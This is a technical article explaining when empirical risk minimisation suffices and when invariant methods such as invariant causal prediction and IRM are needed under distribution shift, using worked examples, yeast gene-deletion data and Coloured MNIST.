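# When Empirical Risk Minimisation Is Enough and When Invariant Learning Is Needed under Distribution Shift

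## What empirical risk minimisation promises and what a distribution shift changes

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to fit a predictive model in statistics and machine learning. An analyst collects past examples, chooses a family of candidate models and keeps the one with the smallest average error on those examples. The procedure does not distinguish features that cause the outcome from features that merely accompany it. For example, a flood-forecasting model can use both upstream rainfall and local sandbag sales, because both predict high water.

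If the town council starts handing out free sandbags, sales fall while floods stay as common as before, and a model that relied on sales to predict floods goes wrong. This is an example of a distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. Invariant learning methods address such shifts by comparing data from several settings and keeping only the relationships that hold in all of them. This discards information, some of it useful, so whether empirical risk minimisation is enough depends on what shifts and what the model is for.

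### Risk and the guarantee for i.i.d. data

A loss measures the error of one prediction. With squared loss, a forecast of 20 degrees on a day that reaches 23 costs 3² = 9. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss, the average over the whole distribution of cases:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here X stands for the features, Y for the outcome and E for the average. Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody sees the whole distribution. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* instead averages the loss over the n training examples, which gives the empirical risk, and picks the function that minimises it. Least squares is an instance of this method, and so is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

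The guarantee behind ERM applies to independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, meaning that every example comes from the same fixed distribution and carries no information about the others. If the family of functions is not too rich, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as n grows. Vapnik stresses that this convergence has to hold across the whole family at once, because otherwise the function with the lowest empirical risk might fit the sample well only by chance. When the condition holds, the risk of the selected function converges to the lowest risk in the family. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, makes the stronger claim that, with no assumptions about the distribution, no algorithm generalises better than ERM in the limit.

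How many examples count as "many" depends on the capacity of the family. For yes-or-no classification, Vapnik gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − η:

true error < training error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n]

The VC dimension h is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A linear rule on 100 features has h = 101. At 95% confidence, the margin above the training error is then about 0.25 with 10,000 examples and about 0.03 with a million. The bound is loose for accurate rules, but in general, when n is small relative to h, even a perfect score on the training data does not guarantee a low error on new data.

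All of this concerns one distribution. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a year or an experimental condition, with its own distribution. The same predictor can have a different risk in each environment.

### Why a spurious feature lowers the risk

Suppose for now that the distribution stays fixed and that the loss is squared error. The best possible predictor is then the conditional mean E[Y|X], the average outcome among all cases with the same feature values, as Vapnik (1999), in *Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, notes. The reason fits on one line. For any predictor f,

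R(f) = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The first term measures how much outcomes vary around their average for a given X, and no function of X can remove this variation. The second is never negative and is zero when f(X) equals E[Y|X].

Now add a feature Z. Every function of X alone is also a function of X and Z that ignores Z, so the best predictor on the larger set can do no worse than before. The reduction in risk is exactly

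E[(E[Y|X,Z] − E[Y|X])²]

which is zero only if knowledge of Z never changes the average outcome. Why Z carries information does not enter the calculation. A spurious feature, one that predicts the outcome without causing it, lowers the attainable risk just as a cause would, and dropping it costs accuracy.

A two-feature example from Arjovsky shows how much accuracy a predictor can lose by ignoring a feature that does not cause the outcome. The outcome is Y = X₁ + noise, and the second feature is X₂ = βY + noise. X₁ is a cause of Y, while X₂ is anti-causal, meaning that Y causes it. X₁ and the two noise terms are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor that uses only X₁ has a risk (expected squared error) of 1, the variance of the noise in Y. With β = 10, the best predictor from both features is (X₁ + 10X₂)/101, and its risk is 1/101. Leaving out X₂ because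 it does not cause Y therefore makes the squared error about a hundred times larger.

The argument is about the lowest attainable risk, which a fitted model only approximates. Each extra feature adds a coefficient to estimate and, for linear rules, raises h in the bound above by one. With few examples, a weak feature can therefore make the fitted model worse, which is a reason to drop features that predict little, whether or not they are causes.

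### When only the inputs shift

A joint distribution of features X and outcomes Y consists of the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X. Covariate shift changes how often each X occurs but not the distribution of Y given X. A clinic may start to see older patients, for instance, while the risk for a patient of a given age and condition stays the same. Concept shift changes the distribution of Y given X, so the same features now go with different outcomes.

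Under covariate shift, E[Y|X] is the same function in the training and test distributions, so the target of ERM doesn't change. For likelihood-based losses, Tian (2024) argues in *Lecture 3* that the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected loss at every value of x, and therefore also overall, however often each x occurs. This helps only if the model is well-specified, meaning that the model family contains the true function. A flexible model also needs training data that cover the new inputs, since examples from one region do little to constrain its predictions in another. A rigid family can do without full coverage if it is known to be right. For example, two noiseless points determine a straight line everywhere.

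In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved a strong version of this for parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters. Under regularity conditions, plain maximum likelihood on the original data matches the best error rate that any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant factor. The error still depends on the shift. In their linear regression example with d features, the training inputs have mean zero and unit variance, while the new inputs have mean α and variance σ². The excess risk is of order (‖α‖² + σ²d)/n, leaving out a logarithmic factor. Small errors in the coefficients matter more when the new inputs lie further away, but the excess risk still falls towards zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. The result does not extend to every richer family of models. Ge and colleagues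 cite work by Ma and co-workers proving that ERM is suboptimal for one class of nonparametric models.

A misspecified model fares worse. Suppose that Y = X² exactly, that the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the analyst fits a straight line. With plenty of data, least squares gives X − 1/6. If the inputs then fall only between ½ and 1, the best line is about 1.5X − 0.54, and the original line's mean squared error is 16 times that of the best line. More data from the original range would not help, because the original line is already the best fit there. A quadratic model would have recovered X² from either range.

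Importance weighting corrects the line. Each training example receives the weight

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

the ratio of how common such an input is in use to how common it was in training. The average of w(x) times the loss over the training distribution equals the average loss over the test distribution, so the weighted fit aims at the right quantity. In the example the weights are 2 above one half and 0 below it, and the lower half of the data drops out. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that these ratios are the best weights for a misspecified model in the limit of large samples, while equal weights are best for a correct one. Samples of moderate size fall between the two extremes, and there Shimodaira chooses the weights with an information criterion, an estimate of the expected loss.

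The method requires someone to know or estimate the ratio, usually from unlabelled inputs collected in the new setting. The ratio must also be finite, which means that the training inputs must cover everything the test distribution can produce, as the textbook chapter *Introduction and Problem Formulation* explains. The same chapter assumes that practical models are always misspecified to some extent. Ge and colleagues reply, in effect, that very large models are expressive enough to come close to correct specification. That is plausible where examples are dense, but much less so at the edges of the data, where a shift often sends the inputs. Weighting the inputs also cannot repair a concept shift, because the reweighted examples still carry the old outcomes.

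### How spurious correlations arise

Concept shift often has a causal explanation. In a causal graph, an arrow points from each cause to its effect, but a feature can predict an outcome even when no arrow points from the feature to the outcome.

One such graph has a common cause with arrows to both. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the lunar phase, which drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. The tide therefore predicts the light, but altering the tide would not change the light. A model that had learned to predict brightness from the tide would fail in a harbour behind a lock gate, where the water barely moves but the moonlight is unchanged. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes the same structure in online reviews. Books attract both positive reviews and many helpfulness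 votes, so a positive tone predicts votes even though it may not cause them.

In an anti-causal graph, the outcome Y causes the feature X, as an illness causes a symptom. Suppose that 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. In a clinic where half the visitors are ill, 90% of those with a cough are ill. In a screening programme where 5% of people are ill, only about 32% of those with a cough are ill. The distribution of Y given X changes between the two settings, even though the rates of coughing among ill and healthy people stay the same.

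Selection creates correlations through the choice of which cases enter the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* supposes that most romantic comedies get many reviews but only excellent horror films do. In a dataset restricted to films with many reviews, the horror genre would then predict a high score, though it might not do so among all films.

Not every correlation of this sort makes ERM fail. Arjovsky discusses the well-known case where most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. The background predicts the animal, but the animal's shape predicts it perfectly, so the background adds nothing once the shape is known. E[Y|X] then depends on shape alone, and with enough varied data ERM would learn this relationship. Models fail on cows at the beach because the data are limited and the models have more parameters than examples.

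*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction theoretically. It compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which searches for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Under covariate shift, both methods converge to E[Y|X] and need similar amounts of data. When there is a common cause or an anti-causal feature, in the linear and polynomial models studied, ERM keeps using the unstable feature however much data it has, while IRM can come close to the predictor that ignores that feature.

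### Invariance, average risk and worst-case risk

A set of features Φ(X) is invariant if P(Y|Φ(X)), the distribution of the outcome given those features, is the same in every environment. Covariate shift is the special case in which the full set of features is invariant. In Arjovsky's two-feature example, Y given X₁ has mean X₁ and variance 1 for every β, so X₁ alone is invariant, but the distribution of Y given both features changes with β. Ahuja and colleagues require only that the conditional mean and variance stay the same, which is a weaker condition.

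Invariance is defined relative to a list of environments. Data from two hospitals that share a record-keeping habit cannot show that a third keeps records differently. An invariant predictor's risk can also still change between environments, since it makes more errors where hard cases are more common. *GRIT* (2025) separates the part of a change in risk that comes from unstable features, which a stable predictor eliminates, from the part that comes from a new distribution of the stable features, which can remain.

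With several environments, a predictor can be scored by its average risk, which weights the environments by how often they occur, or by its worst-case risk, which is the highest risk over a stated set of them. Suppose the two-feature example has training environments with β = 10 and β = 20, in equal shares, and a new environment with β = −200 appears later. Least squares on the pooled training data gives roughly 0.18X₁ + 0.05X₂. The risks are as follows.

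| Predictor | β = 10 (training) | β = 20 (training) | β = −200 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled least squares | 0.29 | 0.08 | about 277 |

If future cases come from the two training environments in the same proportions, the ERM predictor has less than a fifth of the risk of the predictor that uses only X₁. But if β can take any value, every linear predictor with a non-zero weight on X₂ has unlimited worst-case risk, while the risk of the predictor that uses only X₁ stays bounded.

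Minimising the highest risk among the training environments does not solve this. Arjovsky shows that, under technical conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and any such average over β = 10 and β = 20 still favours X₂. The relation between X₂ and Y differs between the two environments, which shows that X₂ is unreliable, and an invariant method uses that difference to extrapolate. Ahuja and colleagues prove that for squared loss the invariant predictor minimises worst-case risk if the set of environments includes one where the other features add nothing.

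The appropriate score depends on the use. Arjovsky judges ERM to be essentially the best available choice when new environments are random draws from the same population as the training ones, the user cares about average risk, and nothing else is known about the problem. Worst-case risk can be dominated by one very noisy environment, in which case it fails to separate two predictors that tie there but differ everywhere else. It also depends on which environments are included in the set. Including β = −200 when no real setting comes near it sacrifices accuracy for unnecessary protection.

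### Prediction and intervention

Everything so far has concerned prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, but an official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The official is considering an intervention, an action that sets or changes a variable.

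Suppose the villagers usually dance when clouds gather. Dancing then predicts rain, and someone indoors who can hear the drums but cannot see the sky should take an umbrella. Once the official starts paying for dances under a clear sky, dancing is no longer a reliable sign of clouds. The chance of rain given a dance falls, but the chance of rain given clouds does not change.

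## Predicting the effects of gene deletions in yeast

A biologist who wants to know which genes control a particular gene in baker's yeast faces the same kind of question as the official paying for the rain dance. One gene's activity can predict another's very well, but the biologist plans to delete a gene, which is an intervention. Each experiment takes laboratory time, so predicting the results would help the biologist choose which experiments to run first.

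In 2014 Patrick Kemmeren and co-workers published data that statisticians can use to check predictions of how deleting one gene affects others. The data give the mRNA levels of 6,170 genes, which measure how active each gene is. In *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016), Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues used 160 samples of ordinary (wild-type) yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They wanted to predict which other genes' activity would change markedly after a deletion absent from the training data.

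The activity levels of the genes YOL067C and YPR089W are highly correlated in wild-type yeast. A regression on those samples would predict an unusual level of YPR089W whenever the level of YOL067C is extreme. Yet in the strain without YOL067C, the activity of YPR089W stayed well within its usual range. YPR089W may affect YOL067C, or a common cause may affect both. In either case, deleting YOL067C would not change YPR089W.

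The correlation is still useful for predictions about unaltered yeast, but *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) uses the same data to show that a linear model built on a non-causal gene predicts badly once an experimenter deletes that gene. If no other gene is informative, the target's average in the training data is a better prediction.

### Invariant causal prediction

The deletions already in the training data can help separate causes from mere correlates. Suppose an experimenter disturbs various genes but does not intervene on the target Y or change how Y depends on its causal parents, the variables that directly cause it. The distribution of Y given those parents then stays the same. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann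 and Meinshausen, 2015) works in the opposite direction, with a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP) that infers causes from invariance.

1. Take every subset S of the candidate variables, including the empty set, and test whether the distribution of Y given S is the same in all environments. Each test has level α, meaning that it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α.
2. Keep every subset that its test does not reject.
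3. Report the variables that belong to all the remaining subsets.

In the linear version, a fast form of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

The intersection in the last step is cautious, because several subsets may pass and only some of them consist of causes. It also gives the method its guarantee:

P(every reported variable is a causal parent of Y) ≥ 1 − α

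The true set of parents passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, it is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection can contain only true parents. This holds even if the tests of other subsets are wrong, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of subsets tested. The intersection is not guaranteed to contain all the parents.

Meinshausen and colleagues give an example with three variables:

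Y = X₂ + ε_Y
X₁ = 2Y + σε₁
X₂ = σε₂

The noise terms ε are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ is the only parent of Y, and X₁ is an effect of Y. σ is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second.

The subset that contains only X₁ is not invariant, because its regression coefficient and error variance differ between the two environments. In the first environment, Y has variance 1 + 1 = 2, X₁ has variance 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, and their covariance is 2 × 2 = 4. The regression coefficient is therefore 4/9, and the error variance is 2 − 4²/9 = 2/9. In the second environment, Y has variance 5, X₁ has variance 24, and their covariance is 10, so the coefficient is 5/12 and the error variance is 5/6. The same calculation for every subset gives the following table.

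| Subset | Coefficients (σ = 1) | Coefficients (σ = 2) | Error variance (σ = 1) | Error variance (σ = 2) | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 | 5 | No |
| X₁ | 4/9 | 5/12 | 2/9 | 5/6 | No |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| X₁ and X₂ | 2/5 and 1/5 | 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | No |

With enough data, only the subset containing X₂ passes, and ICP reports X₂.

ERM would instead give (4X₁ + 5X₂)/13, using least squares on equal shares of the two environments. The risk of this pooled model is about 0.38, compared with 1 for X₂ alone. Suppose an intervention then sets X₁ to −10 and leaves everything else as in the first environment. Y does not change, because X₁ is an effect of Y. But the pooled model predicts that Y will fall by about 3, so its risk rises to about 10.8, while the risk of using X₂ alone is still 1.

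### Worst-case risk under strong interventions

The example is an instance of a general result. Suppose that Y = Xβ + ε, where Xβ is a weighted sum of the variables with zero weight on everything that is not a parent. A predictor with weights b then makes the error

Y − Xb = ε + X(β − b)

If b equals β, the error is ε in every environment, and the risk is always the variance of ε. For any other b, an experimenter can set the variables to values that make X(β − b) as large as desired, so the risk has no upper limit. The causal weights therefore minimise the worst-case risk:

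β = argmin over b of max over e of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²]

Here e ranges over all environments in which the intervention neither acts directly on Y nor changes the mechanism that links Y to its parents, as Bühlmann requires. The result also requires data on all the parents, with noise that is independent of them. The condition from Ahuja and colleagues, that in some environment the other features add nothing, holds here because some interventions break the link between X₁ and Y.

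Gene deletions fit the two conditions fairly well. The experimenter knows which gene is missing, and Peters and colleagues leave out the strain without the target gene when they look for that gene's causes. It is less plausible that every parent is measured, and *Causal Dantzig* (2017) lists hidden common causes among the main difficulties with the yeast data. Outside the laboratory, the assumptions can fail badly enough that causal features predict worse, as in census and hospital records. When a parent is unmeasured, a proxy for it may be worth keeping.

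The result also depends on interventions of unlimited strength. Suppose that in the three-variable example only the noise in X₁ grows, to a standard deviation of s. The pooled predictor then has risk (25 + 16s²)/169, which is below the risk of 1 for X₂ alone when s is less than 3. Switching to X₂ alone would therefore lose accuracy if the disturbances are milder than that.

Bühlmann describes anchor regression, a compromise for bounded shifts. It splits the squared error into the part explained by differences between environments and the remainder, then multiplies the first part by a number γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and larger values protect against larger shifts. A deletion is a large shift because it usually forces a gene's activity outside its normal range.

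### When the method returns the empty set

If σ were 1 in both environments of the example, regressing Y on any subset of the predictors would give the same coefficients and error variance in both. All four subsets would pass, including the empty one, so their intersection would be empty. The same happens with data from a single environment. With weak disturbances or small samples, the tests often lack the power to reject the empty set, and ICP again returns the empty set. An empty result is therefore not evidence that Y has no causes.

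More varied environments help identify the parents of Y. For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that all the parents are identifiable if, for each variable other than Y, some intervention targets only that variable and moves it away from its usual mean. Randomly changing the noise of all these variables at once also suffices. In some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right parent is enough.

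ICP can also return an empty set because an assumption fails. If the environments act directly on Y, or if the true relationship is strongly nonlinear and the test assumes a linear one, typically no subset of variables passes and ICP identifies no causes. If there are hidden common causes, the reported variables are still causes of Y under a technical condition, with the same confidence, but some may be indirect.

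Peters and colleagues used 100 simulated settings to measure how this caution affects ICP's performance. ICP kept its rate of false claims within the intended 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits noise that is not normally distributed.

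### The yeast validation

Meinshausen and colleagues used each of the 6,170 genes in the yeast data in turn as Y. They divided the 1,479 deletions into five blocks, trained on the wild-type samples and four of the blocks, and predicted the effects of the deletions in the fifth, so no prediction used the experiment that tested it. They treated the wild-type samples as one environment and the pooled training deletions as another. Because testing every subset of the other 6,169 genes is infeasible, they first screened the genes to reduce the number of candidates. They then repeated the procedure on random subsamples and ranked pairs of genes by how often ICP selected them.

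A predicted pair counted as a success only if the deleted gene and the target each fell outside the range of its values in all the other samples. Only about 0.1% of the 9.1 million testable pairs met this criterion. The held-out deletions confirmed the first four pairs in ICP's ranking and seven of the first 20, whereas 20 random guesses would give about 0.03 successes. Only one of the seven also appeared in a database of known gene interactions, so a biologist relying on that database would have missed the other six.

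The comparison included the lasso (a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero) and four methods that search for a causal graph. Bühlmann later described their results as indistinguishable from random guessing.

In an earlier test by Peters and colleagues, ICP made few claims when it had to meet a fixed significance level. They counted a prediction as correct if the target gene's expression after the deletion was in the top or bottom 1% of its wild-type distribution, which happens for about 9% of pairs. ICP named eight pairs that could be checked against the deletion data, and six were correct. Of the eight most strongly correlated pairs, one was correct when the correlations came from wild-type data and two when they came from all the data. ICP's result was sensitive to the settings. With a looser requirement on model fit, it named 21 pairs, and only nine were correct.

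### How the choice of deletions affects the score

Long and Ha (2021) argue in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* that the scoring overstated ICP's accuracy. Kemmeren's group deleted genes that they believed to regulate others, rather than picking genes at random. Suppose gene A controls gene B and the two are correlated. A method that predicts an effect in both directions is wrong about B's effect on A. But if the laboratory deleted only A, the evaluation includes the correct prediction and omits the wrong one.

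Long and Ha found signs of this when they repeated the analysis with an updated set of 262 wild-type samples. ICP's top prediction was that YLL019C affects YLL020C, and its third was the reverse. Eight of its first ten testable predictions were correct, but the data contained the reverse deletion for only one of the ten.

They then restricted the scoring to the 2.2 million ordered pairs in which the laboratory had deleted both genes. Every method did worse under this fairer scoring, and ICP came last of the four, behind the lasso and even a lasso with randomly shuffled coefficients. The causal Dantzig, an invariance method that allows for hidden common causes, beat the lasso by only three correct predictions. This seriously weakens the yeast data as evidence that ICP finds causes better than regression does. But because the lasso also did worse, the result does not support using regression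 to predict the effects of interventions either.

Long and Ha also simulated experiments about the same size as the yeast study, with linear effects and no hidden common causes, conditions that should suit ICP. When the target had one cause and one effect of similar strength, the lasso ranked the cause first every time. It never did so when the effect was much more strongly correlated with the target than the cause was, which is the failure the causal argument predicts. ICP did about as well as the shuffled lasso in both cases, mostly because there was too little evidence for it to identify a cause and Long and Ha then substituted the shuffled coefficients. The simulations therefore show that ICP has little power at this sample size, which is compatible with its guarantee.

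Newer methods are designed to have more statistical power. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports high precision and moderate recall on the yeast data, and better results than earlier invariance methods that rely on a preliminary screen. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) mostly agrees with the earlier findings on ten target genes, but its method still returns the empty set for some of them. Both papers use the same deletions for validation, so the bias that Long and Ha describe could affect their scores too. Deleting a random sample of genes would remove this bias.

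## Coloured digits, where a stable and an unstable feature compete

The yeast results are hard to judge partly because nobody has a complete list of each gene's causes. An artificial dataset avoids this problem because its makers decide which feature is stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such dataset, Coloured MNIST. It is made from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the task is to predict a label of 0 or 1 for each image.

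1. Digits from 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25% of these labels flip, which gives the final label.
3. Each digit gets a colour that agrees with the final label with a set probability, where red agrees with 1 and green with 0. The probability is 80% in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

The digit's shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is anti-causal because it depends on the label. Its correlation with the label varies in strength between the training environments and reverses in the test environment.

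### Why the best pooled classifier follows colour

Each training environment has 30,000 images, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), so colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data. A classifier that uses only shape scores 75% there, and one that uses only colour scores 85%.

Colour is right and shape is wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of the pooled images, while shape is right and colour is wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. Colour is therefore right in about 65% of disagreements, so the best classifier on the pooled data follows colour every time, even when it can use both features. Its accuracy is 85%, the same as with colour alone. Shape affects only how confident the classifier should be, which is about 94% when shape and colour agree and 65% when they don't.

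More data would not change this. ERM would converge to the classifier that follows colour, which scores 10% in the test environment.

### The break-even point

If colour agrees with the label with probability c in some environment, predicting the label from colour gives an accuracy of c, and predicting it from shape gives 75%. Colour is the better predictor whenever c is above 75%.

| Environment | Follow colour | Follow shape | Best possible rule |
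|---|---|---|---|
| Training, c = 80% | 80% | 75% | 80%, follow colour |
| Training, c = 90% | 90% | 75% | 90%, follow colour |
| Test, c = 10% | 10% | 75% | 90%, predict the opposite of colour |

In the test environment, colour predicts the label better than shape does, but only for a rule that reverses the correlation seen in training, and nobody could know to reverse it without some labels from that environment. If c can take any value, 75% is the highest accuracy that any rule can guarantee, because at c = 50% colour carries no information about the label.

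If a share π of future images comes from the test environment and the rest resemble the pooled training data, a classifier that follows colour has an average accuracy of 0.85 − 0.75π. This stays above 75% until π reaches about 13%. ERM is the better choice for someone who cares about average accuracy and expects reversals to be rarer than that.

The result depends as much on the label noise as on the colours. If only 10% of the labels were flipped, a classifier using only shape would be 90% accurate, and the best pooled classifier would follow shape. It switches to colour once the noise rises above 15%. With no noise, shape alone would be enough to predict the label, as in the cows and camels example.

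Many real image datasets may be closer to that case. Arjovsky and colleagues note that when people label images by looking at them, the label depends on the image in much the same way everywhere, so ERM has a good chance of working. They contrast this with predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the label does not come from the image.

### The IRM objective

Invariant causal prediction would not help with these images, because it searches for subsets of variables and a single pixel is neither a cause of the label nor an effect of it. IRM instead learns a representation Φ, a function that turns an image into features, and a classifier w that turns those features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as a constrained problem:

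minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

Here w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w, and Rᵉ is the risk in environment e. Minimising the sum favours accurate prediction, as in ERM. The constraint rules out any representation for which the best classifier differs between environments.

Suppose Φ keeps only the colour and the loss is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The best classifier then assigns the label matching the colour a probability of 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other. No single classifier is best in both, so this representation breaks the constraint. If Φ keeps only the shape, the best classifier assigns the label matching the shape a probability of 75% in both environments, so the constraint is satisfied. A Φ that outputs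 the same value for every image also satisfies the constraint when the two labels are equally common, but its risk is higher, so IRM selects shape.

IRM can reject colour only if the loss depends on the predicted probabilities, because the probability of each label given the colour differs between the two training environments. If the risk counted mistakes instead, "follow colour" would be the best classifier in both environments, and colour would satisfy the constraint.

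### IRMv1, the version that people run

The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it for a given Φ means solving a separate minimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. They also fixed the classifier at w = 1, so that Φ produces the prediction itself. This loses little in principle, since Φ can absorb any rescaling of w. The result is IRMv1:

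minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ

- Rᵉ(Φ) is the ordinary risk in environment e.
- The derivative measures whether the risk in that environment would fall if someone multiplied every output of Φ by a number slightly above or below 1. It is zero when w = 1 is already the best multiplier.
- Squaring the derivative makes deviations in either direction count.
- λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 and environments of equal size, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

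For example, take the best pooled predictor that uses only colour. It gives the matching label a probability of 85%, which corresponds to an output of ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. For this predictor the derivative is the output times the gap between the predicted and actual rates of agreement:

- where colour agrees 80% of the time: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.087
- where colour agrees 90% of the time: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) ≈ −0.087

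The predictor is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the predictor's confidence unchanged, but their squares add up to about 0.015. Both derivatives are zero for a predictor that uses only shape and gives its predicted label a probability of 75%.

The penalty is small compared with the difference in risk. Summed over the two environments, the cross-entropy is about 0.85 for the colour predictor and 1.12 for the shape predictor. With the penalty added, weighted by λ, the shape predictor has the lower total only if λ is above about 19. This threshold is only a rough guide because a network can also learn compromises between the two, but it shows why a weak penalty has little effect.

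IRMv1 has weaker guarantees than the constrained problem suggests. Its objective is not convex, so the solution can depend on where training starts. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments stays invariant in others, but the number of training environments they require grows with the number of features. Later proofs show that IRM can fail with too few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues have no such theorem for nonlinear models, such as the network they trained on the digits with only two environments.

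### The published accuracies

Arjovsky and colleagues trained one small neural network with ERM, another with IRM, and a third with ERM on greyscale versions of the images. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal classifier that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |

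ERM does much worse than guessing in the test environment, as expected from the arithmetic. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the most that any rule based on shape and colour can achieve on new images, so the network must have memorised some of its training examples. Its test accuracy is also above the 10% it would get by following colour alone. A network that recognised every shape would score 17% if it followed shape instead of colour in about one in nine of the images where the two disagree.

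IRM's accuracy is about 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test environment. On these figures, IRM has the higher average accuracy if more than a quarter of future images come from the test environment. The real threshold is probably slightly lower, because memorisation inflates ERM's training score. IRM still uses colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues found that its predictions were not perfectly invariant, especially at the extremes, where there are few examples to compare.

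The greyscale model beats IRM by six points in the test environment. An analyst who already knows that colour is unreliable is therefore better off removing it and using ERM. IRM is useful when the analyst knows which environment each example came from but not which feature is unstable.

Other versions of the dataset give less favourable results. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours. In one test, the proportions of these colours were 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, even with the code that Arjovsky and colleagues released, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. This could be because the two labels shared no colours. Colour would then determine the label in both environments, so its relation to the label would not vary and IRM would not penalise its use.

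*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also swapped the roles of the features, so that colour was stable and the digit was not. IRMv1's failures were clearest in these experiments. IRMv1's success on the original dataset therefore doesn't show that it will find whichever feature is stable.

### Four versions of the problem

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether IRM's advantage depends on how the correlation between colour and label arises. They compared the original dataset with three new versions.

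- **Anti-causal.** This is the original dataset, in which colour depends on the final label.
- **Confounded.** Colour depends on whether the label flipped in step 2. The flip is then a common cause of the label and the colour. Colour alone says almost nothing about the label, but a classifier can read the shape and reverse its answer when the colour indicates a flip. This rule is right 90% and 80% of the time in the training environments and 10% in the test environment.
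- **Hybrid.** Colour depends on the label with probability 80% and on the flip otherwise.
- **Covariate shift.** No labels flip. Ahuja and colleagues coloured the digits at random, then kept 90% or 80% of the images whose colour agreed with the label and 10% or 20% of the others. In the test environment they reversed these proportions. Colour still correlates with the label, but shape determines the label completely, so the distribution of the label given the whole image does not change.

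Their theory gives a sufficient number of training examples for each method, assuming a finite list of H candidate models. In the table, ν is the excess risk that the analyst will accept, ε is the allowed violation of the invariance constraint, and δ is the probability of failure. L and L′ are upper bounds on the loss and on its derivative with respect to w.

| Type of shift | Method | Sufficient number of examples | Reaches the invariant predictor? |
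|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | (8L²/ν²) ln(2H/δ) | Yes |
| Covariate shift | IRM | the larger of (8L²/ν²) ln(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) ln(2/δ) | Yes |
| Common cause or anti-causal feature | ERM | (8L²/ν²) ln(2H/δ) | No |
| Common cause or anti-causal feature | IRM | (16L′⁴/ε²) ln(2H/δ) | Yes |

Under covariate shift, with a million candidate models and δ = 5%, the first expression for IRM is only 4% larger than the one for ERM. The second expression does not depend on H, the set of candidate models, so it matters less as H grows.

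With a common cause or an anti-causal feature, IRM comes within √ε of the invariant predictor's coefficients. Halving that distance means dividing ε by four, which takes 16 times as many examples. For polynomials of degree p in n features, the result also requires on the order of nᵖ environments, so a quadratic model with ten features would need about a hundred. The digit experiments again used only two environments, so they test the pattern the theory predicts rather than the theorem itself.

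The percentages below are errors in the test environment, where lower is better.

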